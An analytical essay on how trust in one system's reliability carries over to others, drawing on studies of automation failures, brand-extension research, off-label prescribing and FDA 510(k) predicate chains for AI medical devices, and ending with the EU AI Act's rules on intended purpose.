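Rice and colleagues added two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full. Unlike Longoni and colleagues, they included comparison groups that read the same story without the failure. People who read about the failure reported less trust in other devices too, including the plane's landing gear and the car's antilock brakes.

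Some of this distrust may be sensible, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear. Rice and colleagues found that the people who most dislike automation failures lost the most trust, and that age, sex, income and experience with automation did not predict the loss. But only about 50 people read about the masks and about 60 read about the fuel light, too few to rule out moderate effects of those traits.

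### Other systems and other domains

Distrust of Kentucky's algorithm after a failure in Arkansas is transfer between systems in one domain, while the essay and the malaria tablets involve transfer between domains within one system. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) combined the two in a survey experiment with several algorithms and different tasks. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the tasks included forecasting and sorting things into categories, and poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that failure weakens people's general belief that humans and AI can work well together. *One Bad Apple* is a short conference paper, so it adds less support than the 13 studies of government services.

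| Study | Failure | Later judgment | Same system? | Same domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | One state's benefits algorithm | Another state's benefits algorithm | No | Yes |
| Keller and Rice | Aid on one gauge | Aid on another gauge | Partly | Yes |
| Rice and colleagues | Oxygen masks | Autopilot, landing gear and other devices | Partly | No |
| Richardson and colleagues | One algorithm | Unrelated algorithms | No | No |
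| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Confident mistakes in one subject | The same system in another subject | Yes | No |

A failure should count for less as evidence when it involves both a different system and a different domain. Suppose reliability correlates at 0.5 between systems and at 0.5 between essays and medical advice. In the simplest case the correlations multiply, so one assistant's reliability on essays correlates at only 0.25 with another's on medical advice. If a rival company's assistant is 2 standard deviations below average at essays, a traveller should expect their own assistant to be 0.5 standard deviations below average at advice on malaria tablets. If their own assistant were that bad at essays, they should expect its malaria advice to be 1 standard deviation below average.

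### What users did after a real controversy

Most of this evidence comes from people who read a story and gave a rating. Few studies have examined how publicized AI incidents affect the use of other systems, and the clearest recent case concerned a company's conduct rather than a system's mistake. In late February 2026, the AI company Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal. That deal had similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

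*ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), by the app-data firm Sensor Tower, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day on 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads. Disapproval of one system therefore sent some users to another rather than turning them against AI in general. The percentages don't show what share of ChatGPT's users left, and someone who deletes an app in protest may still think its answers are good.

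People also keep using systems they know to be unreliable. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, cites researchers who say that people who get news from chatbots know the answers are imperfect and ask anyway. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a sharp rise in AI use overall. Bad publicity from incidents may have slowed this growth, but it hasn't stopped it.

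Distrust may also wear off. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* found that people took less advice from an inaccurate algorithm than from an equally inaccurate human, but that this gap was largest at first and tended to shrink over the following days. Participants were judging the algorithm that had given them the bad advice, and no comparable study has followed distrust of other systems over time.

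### Whether distrust restrains authority

If failures lower trust this widely, distrust might stop institutions from giving AI systems authority they haven't earned. Longoni and colleagues' studies offer some support. In one, people who read about an algorithm's failure in one police department rated their trust in another department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 when both departments relied on a person. A police chief who expects that reaction has a reason to be careful, though the study again lacked a comparison group that hadn't read about a failure.

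But the people who distrust a system are often not the people who decide how much authority it has. In three further studies, participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection from an agency that used an algorithm, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on a 7-point scale. Applicants usually can't choose whether an algorithm or an official handles their case, so they can avoid the algorithm only by not applying. The algorithm keeps its authority over everyone who still applies, and some people who don't apply go without money they need.

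Keeping a human in charge can also limit distrust of AI. When Longoni and colleagues described a second algorithm that only assisted a human decision-maker, expected mistakes fell from 5.39 to 4.30. Participants may have assumed that the human would catch errors, which is reasonable if the human does check. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, people trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change reliably. A doctor who routinely approves whatever a system recommends may likewise get most of the blame for its mistakes.

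Distrust also depends on someone noticing the failure. Suppose an assistant makes mistakes in 10% of essays, and users notice 80% of them. It also makes mistakes in 30% of its answers about drug interactions, but users notice only 5% of those. Users will see 8 mistakes per 100 essays and 1.5 per 100 drug answers, so the assistant will seem safer on drug interactions even though it makes mistakes there three times as often. Corrections can take years even when the people affected have every reason to complain. An automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud, and the state seized one couple's tax refunds three years in a row before it reversed the charge.

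When a failure becomes public, people may also come to distrust systems that deserve trust. Suppose one medical system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and a hospital expects 85% from both. A scandal involving a third system lowers both expectations to 75%. The hospital's calibration has improved, since 75% is their true average, but its resolution is still zero because it can't tell the two systems apart. If it requires 80% accuracy, it would have accepted both before the scandal and will now reject both, although one meets the requirement. To find out which one, it would have to test them on its own patients' cases.

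## Brand extension and reputation in new product categories

Shoppers often can't tell a good product from a bad one before they buy, so companies offer them a familiar name to go by. A brand extension is a new product sold under a name that customers already know from another product. Bijmolt (2023), in *Meta-Analysis in Marketing*, distinguishes line extensions, which stay in the original product category, from category extensions, which enter a new one. Peng, Bijmolt and colleagues (2023) report in *Turning Brand Extensions into Success Stories* that almost 70% of new packaged consumer goods in the United States are brand extensions.

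Diet Coke is among the best-known successful brand extensions. Coca-Cola had sold a diet cola since 1963, but called it Tab. In 1982 the company put its own name on a new one and promoted it with a campaign that the *Wall Street Journal* estimated at $100 million. Within about two years, Diet Coke was the best-selling diet soft drink in the United States. Both drinks came from the same company, so the name probably explains part of the difference, although Diet Coke also had its own recipe and a very large advertising budget.

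The French company Bic was less successful with perfume. It had already expanded successfully from pens into lighters and razors, and in the late 1980s it launched a range of scents. They cost about $5 in the United States and came in small glass sprays that looked like Bic's lighters. Few people bought them, and Bic withdrew them within a few years. Customers trusted Bic to make cheap, disposable things that worked, but most people don't want a perfume to be cheap and disposable.

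### What makes a new product fit

Most later work on brand extensions builds on a 1990 study by the marketing researchers David Aaker and Kevin Keller. They asked 107 business students about six brands, including Crest toothpaste, Heineken beer and McDonald's, and 20 products those brands did not sell, such as Crest chewing gum, Heineken popcorn and photo processing by McDonald's. The students rated on seven-point scales how good they expected each product to be and how likely they were to try it, and Aaker and Keller averaged the two ratings.

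The students also rated the quality of each original brand and how well each new product fitted it. Aaker and Keller divided fit into three parts. Two products are complements if people use them together, like skis and ski boots. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as wine can replace beer with a meal. Skill is transferable if people think the maker of the first product has the staff, equipment and knowledge to make the second.

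In Aaker and Keller's study, a brand's good reputation helped mainly when the new product fitted the old one in at least one way, much as people who watched a household robot extended more trust to similar tasks. The students in the study also thought less of extensions that seemed very easy to make. Aaker and Keller suggested that people might see a famous name on a trivial product as an attempt to charge more for it.

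Of the three parts of fit, transferable skill is the most relevant to the correlation benchmark. Complementary use can make an extension feel natural without being evidence of quality. People use toothpaste and toothbrushes together, but a company that makes good toothpaste may not know how to make a good toothbrush.

### Whether the result held up

The students judged products that didn't exist, so they had only the name and the category to go on. There were also few students, and their views of six brands might not hold elsewhere. In *Do we really know how consumers evaluate brand extensions?*, Bottomley and Holden (2001) therefore reanalysed the original data together with seven replications from around the world. They found that brand quality and fit each improved people's opinion of an extension and strengthened the other's effect. The size of these effects varied by brand and culture.

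Echambadi, Arroniz and colleagues (2006) reanalyzed the same data in *Empirical Generalizations From Brand Extension Research* and concluded that Bottomley and Holden had incorrectly estimated the separate effects of quality and fit. In the reanalysis, quality and fit had an effect only in combination.

The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose an extension's rating rises by 0.1 × quality × fit, with both measured from 1 to 7. An extra point of brand quality then adds 0.1 points when fit is 1 and 0.7 points when fit is 7. The average effect of quality is about 0.4, but the effect at a fit of zero is zero. Bottomley and Holden used residual centering, which removes from the quality × fit term whatever quality and fit can predict separately. Their figure for quality is therefore closer to an average effect, while a "simple effect" in Echambadi and colleagues' sense is the effect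 when the other factor is zero. In both analyses, a strong brand helps more when the fit is better.

That pattern also held for products people could buy. Kaur and Pandit (*Consumer Evaluation of Brand Extension*, 2014) surveyed 837 people in India about real extensions of real brands, then compared the results with earlier replications. Across 13 datasets, quality, fit and their combination generally predicted people's attitudes. In 2006, Franziska Völckner and Henrik Sattler compared a longer list of influences and found that fit mattered most, followed by marketing support, then people's attachment to the parent brand, retailers' willingness to stock the product and experience with the parent brand.

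The largest synthesis is the meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues, which according to Bijmolt includes 2,134 correlations from 124 papers, covering 43,849 cases between 1990 and 2020. The researchers express the average results as probabilities, where 50% would mean no relationship. A stronger parent brand has a 60.6% chance of producing a more positive response to the extension, and a better fit has a 61.4% chance.

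These probabilities can be turned back into approximate correlations. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the higher of two cases on one measure is also higher on the other is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. Setting this equal to 60.6% gives a correlation of about .33 for brand strength, and 61.4% gives about .35 for fit. Peng and colleagues advise managers to pay more attention to fit because it is slightly more influential, but a difference this small is a thin basis for choosing between them.

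Peng and colleagues also found that a strong brand helped a little even when the fit was poor, whereas Echambadi and colleagues had found no effect of quality alone. Similar product features and images helped more than similar occasions for use, which suggests that people care about more than whether two products go together. The data, from 26 countries, showed no evidence that the effects differed by region, although Bottomley and Holden had reported differences between cultures.

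These findings don't show whether buyers trust extensions too much. Applying the benchmark requires the correlation between the real quality of the old product and that of the new one, but the .33 is the correlation between a brand's strength and people's response. Some of the .33 may also be illusory halo.

Evidence from prices and sales comes closer to measuring reliance. Sattler, Völckner and colleagues (2010) estimated that each extra point of the parent brand's perceived quality, on a seven-point scale, raised the price premium for an extension by 0.208, about a tenth of the products' average price of 2.04. Noticing advertising improved people's attitude to an extension but did not directly raise the premium.

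Competing products can weaken the effect of a parent brand's reputation. *Call back the jury* (2013) found that when people could compare an extension with its competitors, fit and parent quality mattered less than how familiar its brand was relative to the others, especially for their choices. The students in Aaker and Keller's study rated each product without competitors, so their answers may overstate how much a good reputation would help in a shop.

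Only 30% of extensions in American packaged goods survive their first two years, which Peng and colleagues describe as similar to the rate for new brands. The name may still have value, because companies may rely on a strong name to sell weaker products, and they may drop an extension that would have satisfied a smaller firm. But a good name doesn't save most products that customers or retailers don't want.

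### The name as a bond

Buyers can have a good reason to trust a familiar name even when the old and new products require different skills. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) models umbrella branding, in which a firm sells several products under one name. In the model, the firm knows how good its new product is, but buyers can't judge it until they have used it. By using its established name, the firm posts its reputation as a bond, which it loses if the product is bad.

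The bond works because buyers disappointed by a new product with the established name may decide that the established product is bad too. They would have less reason to do so if the new product had a separate name, since one of the two might still be good. A firm with a bad new product therefore has a reason not to sell it under the established name, so buyers can treat the name as evidence of quality.

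For this to work, buyers must be able to detect bad quality, and the firm must lose future sales when they do. Suppose a firm knows that its new product is bad. Its established name would bring in an extra $8 million from the product before buyers found out. The firm gains by using the name unless

chance of detection × future profit lost > $8 million

| Chance that buyers detect the bad quality | Future profit lost if they do | Expected loss | Does using the name pay? |
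|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |

If the firm stands to lose $50 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 16% to deter it from putting its name on the bad product. Delay also weakens the bond. If the loss comes ten years later and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the $50 million is worth about $19 million today, and the chance of detection has to exceed 40%.

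A brand name can be informative even if the bond doesn't deter every firm from putting it on a bad product. Hakenes and Peitz found in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* that a firm may sometimes choose low quality under a shared name. Suppose half of all new products are good, and all of the good ones but only one in five of the bad ones carry an established name. A buyer who sees the name should then think the product is 83% likely to be good. If nothing deters the firms with bad products, they will all use the name too, and the figure falls to 50%.

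In this argument, the quality of a firm's old and new products is correlated because the firm chooses where to put its name. A toothpaste company may know nothing about bicycles, but it can hire people who do, test the bicycles they make, and refuse to put its name on a bad one. If buyers relied only on this reasoning, fit would probably matter less than it does in the surveys.

Wernerfelt's original model assumed that using an established name costs more than creating a new one. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 2012), he admits that he never liked this assumption. Sridhar Moorthy had just published a model that assumes the opposite, as most practitioners do. If using the established name is cheaper, firms with bad products want to use theirs too, and the name no longer separates good products from bad. Keller wrote in a commentary published alongside Wernerfelt's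 that, in Moorthy's analysis, extensions signal quality only under highly constrained conditions.

Wernerfelt replies that a shared name has hidden costs. It exposes the old product to risk, blurs what the brand stands for and limits how the firm can set prices. He suggests that Moorthy's result implies these costs are large, but this assumes that names signal quality, which was the point in dispute. His better evidence is empirical work on how one product's reputation affects another product. He also reports that managers often describe their aims as signalling, though this is evidence only of what they hope buyers will infer.

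### What a failed extension does to the parent brand

A brand name acts as a bond on a new product's quality only to the extent that a bad product damages the rest of the brand. Rasmusen (2016), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, describes a 2001 study by Swaminathan and colleagues, who used supermarket scanner data on a food company with a sizeable share of its market. After a new product under the company's brand name failed, existing buyers of the parent brand bought less of it. The study also found that experience with a parent brand made households more likely to try an extension, but not more likely to buy it again.

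A brand can also suffer when it is unclear whether its product is at fault. In the mid-1980s, American drivers complained that the Audi 5000 accelerated without warning. Federal investigators later concluded that most cases of sudden acceleration happened because drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Mary Sullivan found in 1990 that the complaints had also reduced demand for other Audi models. When buyers mistakenly blame a product, sharing its brand name becomes riskier even for firms with good products. Some of these firms may therefore sell a new product under a separate name, so buyers can infer less about its quality from the absence of the familiar brand.

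Experiments suggest that a disappointing new product harms some beliefs about a brand more than others. Barbara Loken and Deborah Roedder John found in 1993 that people who learned of a new product that was not gentle came to see the personal-care brand behind it as less gentle. In 1998 they and Christopher Joiner found that beliefs about a flagship product, such as Johnson & Johnson's baby shampoo, held up better than beliefs about the company's products in general.

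This is a problem for the bond, because the flagship often earns most of the money. A customer who has washed a child's hair with the same shampoo for years knows how gentle it is, whatever the company's latest lotion is like. Wernerfelt's penalty depends on buyers changing their minds about the established product, and they have less reason to do that the better they know it. In the numerical example, the loss might then be $10 million instead of $50 million, and the company would sell the bad product even if buyers had an even chance of detecting it.

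### Entering a field where failures stay hidden

People's willingness to trust a company, professional or AI system in a new field depends largely on how well they think that field fits the old one. How safe it is to extend that trust depends on whether someone discovers poor work and penalizes whoever is responsible. Both points apply to a shampoo maker entering a new market, a surgeon who starts giving diet advice, and IBM, which put the name of its quiz-playing system, Watson, on products for cancer doctors. People may see a close fit even where poor work is unlikely to be discovered. For example, a traveller may use one assistant to plan a route, write to the hotel and choose malaria tablets, and these tasks seem to belong together because they are all part of the same trip.

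Most travellers who get poor advice about malaria tablets won't catch the disease, and those who do may blame bad luck. Researchers or journalists could test the advice and publicize the errors, which would make everyone more likely to detect them. But users would still see that the assistant corrects essays well, and many would have no reason to stop paying for it.

The traveller may also be looking for a sign of quality that the company behind the assistant never gave. Coca-Cola had to decide that a diet cola was ready to carry its name, but a general-purpose assistant can give advice on malaria tablets as soon as a user asks, whether or not anyone at the company has judged it fit to do so.

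## Off-label drugs and medical devices cleared by resemblance

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for a named use, called an indication. The company usually checks the drug's safety in a small group of people, looks for a useful dose in patients with the condition, and then compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger trials. FDA reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks for those patients. If they approve the drug, its label lists the condition it treats, the patients it is for and the dose.

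Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved. This is called off-label prescribing, and it is legal because the FDA regulates what companies sell and how they advertise it, but not how doctors practise medicine. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* recounts that the US Supreme Court has called off-label prescribing an "accepted and necessary corollary" of that arrangement. The paper also notes that the public commonly assumes the FDA has approved every use of a prescription drug.

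Validation drift is the spread of use beyond what anyone has validated, without new testing. Off-label prescribing often fits this description, but researchers may have run good trials of a new use that the company never asked the FDA to add to the label. Measuring drift therefore requires checking the evidence behind each use.

### Prescriptions with and without good evidence

In 2006, David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford published a study of how often doctors prescribed drugs off-label and how much scientific support those uses had. They used a 2001 survey in which American office-based doctors reported the drugs they prescribed and the diagnosis for each. For 160 common drugs, they classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label,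 and 73% of those had little or no support. Poorly supported uses therefore made up about 15% of all uses of these drugs.

Little support often means that nobody has run a good trial, so some of these treatments may have worked. In 2016, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues examined whether the missing evidence affected patients' safety. They followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who started 151,305 courses of medication between 2005 and 2009. The patients' doctors used an electronic system that recorded the reason for each prescription, so the researchers could tell which ones were off-label.

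Patients had 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 patient-months when they took a drug for an approved use, and 21.7 when they took one off-label without strong evidence. After adjustment for differences between patients, the second rate was 54% higher, or roughly one extra adverse event for every 120 patients treated for a year. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the adjusted rate was only 10% higher than for approved uses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

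Doctors may try untested uses on patients who are sicker or have already reacted badly to the standard drugs, and statistical adjustment removes only part of that difference. But doctors probably choose well-supported off-label uses for similar patients, and the rate of adverse events hardly rose with those uses. This suggests that good evidence for a use matters more to safety than whether the label lists it.

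More recent figures for the United States are similar to Radley's. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* estimates that 25% of prescription drug uses between 2016 and 2021 were off-label, but its methods differ too much from Radley's for the comparison to show a rise. It also links off-label use with worse health, though worse health could be a cause of off-label prescribing as well as a result. Estimates of how much off-label use lacks evidence vary more. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reviews recent Chinese studies, one of which found insufficient evidence for 19% of off-label prescriptions and another for 62%.

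Off-label use can also start early. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research by Berger and colleagues, who found that as many as 43% of prescriptions were off-label within six months of a drug's approval. Doctors can't have had much experience with a drug by then.

### Treating patients whom trials leave out

Doctors have good reasons to prescribe off-label when no approved use fits their patients, many of whom would otherwise get no treatment. Companies have historically left children and pregnant women out of drug trials for safety reasons, and rare diseases have too few patients to attract much research. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription, and that doctors use 50% to 75% of cancer therapies off-label.

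The inference from the tested use to the new one may also be sound. A drug that shrinks a tumour in 40-year-olds will probably have a similar effect on the same tumour in a 16-year-old, though the right dose may differ. By the correlation benchmark, the doctor should expect less from the drug against a different cancer, and even less against a disease unrelated to cell growth.

Off-label prescribing doesn't inevitably cause harm. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* followed 230 children at an Italian hospital and found adverse reactions at similar rates with off-label prescriptions (13.0%) and other prescriptions (13.4%). Children who took two or three off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction than those who took none, but this may not be because the drugs were off-label. These children were taking several drugs at once and may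 have been more seriously ill.

Gabapentin shows how one successful drug can lead to both good and bad off-label uses. The FDA approved it in 1993 under the name Neurontin as an add-on treatment for epileptic seizures. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, then promoted it to doctors for pain, migraine, bipolar disorder and other conditions. In Radley's data from 2001, 83% of its use was off-label, a higher share than for any other drug. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty to illegal promotion and agreed to pay $430 million. Prosecutors said it had promoted the drug for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo worked at least as well.

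The FDA approved gabapentin in 2002 for the nerve pain that can follow shingles, after trials showed that it helped. Doctors could not have predicted from its record with seizures that it would work for this pain and fail for bipolar disorder, so they needed trials of each use.

### Clearing a device by comparing it with another

Most new medical devices that the FDA reviews never go through trials like those for a new drug. Instead, under a procedure called 510(k), the maker names a device already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that its own device is substantially equivalent. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the maker must submit data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

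The US National Institutes of Health's guide for inventors, *510k Pre Submission Meetings* (2023), calls checking the intended use a critical step in choosing a predicate. But lawmakers did not want the term "substantially equivalent" to cover only identical devices, according to a 1976 congressional report quoted in FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*. FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* puts the average submission at about 35 pages.

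This is a sensible way to treat small improvements. A company that improves the valve on a blood-pressure cuff would learn little from repeating years of research on cuffs, and patients would wait longer for the new valve. Problems begin when companies use each new device as the predicate for the next.

### A long way in small steps

Suppose the first version of a program lets a radiologist measure a lump on a chest scan by hand, and its maker tests whether the measurements are accurate. The next four products might change as follows.

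| Product | What it does | Difference from its predicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets the radiologist measure a lump by hand | None (the original) |
| 2 | Measures a lump the radiologist clicks on | The software draws the outline |
| 3 | Finds and measures every lump, for the radiologist to check | The software does the searching |
| 4 | Marks the lumps most likely to be cancer | The software judges the lumps |
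| 5 | Puts the day's scans in order of urgency | The software decides who waits |

A maker could describe the intended use of all five as helping radiologists assess chest scans. Each step looks modest, but the accuracy tests on the first product are almost no evidence of whether the fifth leaves a cancer patient at the bottom of the list. In practice, the FDA would probably stop this chain somewhere. In 2018, for example, it used De Novo, a separate route for new kinds of device, to review the first software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes.

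Performance can drift too, even if the task stays the same. Suppose the original finds 90% of tumours, each new product finds 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate, and reviewers accept any drop of less than 3 points. All the products pass, but the fifth successor finds only 80%. A reviewer who compared it with the original would have rejected it. Reviewers may also miss such small drops, because in a test on 300 patients with tumours, the margin of error around a 90% result is more than 3 points either way.

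If each device's real quality correlates at 0.9 with that of its predicate, then in the simplest case the correlations multiply along the chain. The correlation with the original device is 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten. If the original is 2 standard deviations above average, the best estimate for its tenth successor is only 0.7 standard deviations above average. New tests along the way can restore the lost information.

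The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball in a metal socket, without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because unusually many patients needed a second operation. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The regulatory news service RAPS, in *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence*, blames metal-on-metal hip disasters like this one on a failure to appreciate how new versions differed from earlier ones.

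A predicate's record gives some indication of whether a new device will be recalled. Medtech Insight's *Recall Chances Higher For 510(k) Devices With Recalled Predicates, Studies Show* describes two studies that found more recalls among devices with recalled predicates. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* reports that devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 were slightly less likely to be recalled when even their newest predicate was relatively old. When that predicate was one standard deviation older, the chance of recall was 0.78 percentage points lower, a drop of about 7% relative to the average. This may be because users had had more time to discover the older predicates' faults.

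### The ancestors of AI devices

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices had first-generation predicates without AI. Tasks also changed often from one device to the next, especially in radiology, and Muehlematter and colleagues consider these changes a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is somewhat reassuring, but faults that no one notices don't lead to recalls.

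The pattern continued in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 155 AI devices cleared through 510(k) that year. They had 141 different main predicates, 50 of which did not use AI.

A predicate device that doesn't use AI is a weak guide to how an AI device will fail. Software that measures a lump by fixed rules applies the same rules in every hospital, but a program trained on one hospital's scans may do worse with another hospital's scanner or with patients unlike those it was trained on. A comparison on scans like the ones used in training won't reveal this.

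Few of these devices have gone through trials with patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, nearly 97% of them through 510(k). Public summaries gave some details of a study for 53% of them, but only six described a randomized trial. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a later analysis of 1,357 devices by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues. Only 2.5% had links to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

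Most of the other devices have still had some testing. Makers commonly run their software on stored scans and compare its answers with those of specialists. This can show that the software finds tumours accurately, but not that patients live longer when hospitals use it. Abulibdeh's team would require a study of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials with at least 2,000 afterwards, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

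Marketing can make a clearance seem to cover more than it does. Craven (2023), in *Study*, describes research that compared companies' advertising with the summaries of their 510(k) clearances. Some companies advertised AI features that the summaries did not mention. A hospital that buys such a device for those features may think the FDA has examined them.

### Changes agreed in advance

AI software also changes after clearance, as its makers retrain it on new data. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has allowed makers to include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

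A maker of software that detects tumours might plan to retrain it on scans from new brands of scanner, provided it still finds 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test cases. Changes under a plan should generally keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to turn the software into a tool for diagnosing heart disease.

The law also limits chains of small changes. A competitor that wants to use the tumour software as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker later updated under its plan. This prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the starting point for the next device, but it doesn't limit chains in which the FDA reviewed every device.

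### Advice that doctors are supposed to check

Software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Congress set in 2016 and two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines. Its recommendations must be for a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

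In January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation of these conditions. It still thinks software fails the third condition if it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. But it no longer intends to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". The agency also made the change without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size.

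The table shows where Faruq and Deoras draw the line in three pairs of examples.

| Device rules not enforced | Device rules enforced |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
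| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the scan to produce the findings |

These distinctions depend on the kind of data and how much time the doctor has, not on whether the FDA has seen evidence that the recommendations are good. The agency recommends that makers describe their validation studies in plain language, but leaves doctors to judge the studies.

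Faruq and Deoras acknowledge automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. They say it gets worse under time pressure, which is why the FDA keeps urgent decisions under its device rules. But a doctor with plenty of time may also check too little. Under the strong version of the halo effect, a doctor who admires a program may read its reasons less critically, even though they are all on the screen.

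### The European rules on purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also starts from a system's intended purpose, which it defines as the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices, must manage risks, test for accuracy and allow for human oversight.

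Under Article 25, an organization takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same applies if it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, and this rule explicitly covers general-purpose AI systems. The original provider must normally supply information to the new one, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

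These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Article 25, where a product's own law protects people equally well.

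Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their providers significantly change the design. But a system's use can drift without any change in design, as when a hospital buys a program for one group of patients and its staff gradually start using it for another. Whether Article 25 then applies to the hospital may depend on proof that the hospital changed the program's purpose, which is hard to establish because gradual changes in habit leave few records.

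### Software with no single purpose

A company that sells stroke-detection software has told regulators what the software is for, so they know what to test. A general-purpose model can discuss strokes, contracts and holiday plans, and its maker may never have described it as a medical product.

In the United States, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA can infer that intention from the label, advertising and other evidence. But if a company sells an assistant for everyday tasks and says it is not for medical use, a traveller's question about malaria tablets probably doesn't make it a medical device. The traveller doesn't become a provider under the AI Act either, because the Act's duties for users cover only professional use.

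| Use of a general-purpose model | US device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds it into a product that detects strokes on scans | Apply to the product | Will apply from August 2028 |
| A hospital adopts it to decide which emergency patients to see first | Unclear if its maker did not intend this | Will probably make the hospital the provider, from December 2027 |
| A traveller asks it about malaria tablets | Probably don't apply | No duty to test it for this use |

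The rules are therefore strictest when a company openly claims a medical purpose and weakest when people find that purpose themselves. Makers of general-purpose models already have some duties under the AI Act, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the new law left them in place. These duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. They don't require makers to test each kind of advice a model gives.

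Off-label prescribing has protections that the traveller's case lacks. The drug has passed trials for at least one medical use, and a trained doctor decides whether to prescribe it for another and can lose their licence for deciding badly. The assistant may not be approved for any medical use, and the person who decides to use it for one may know nothing about medicine.

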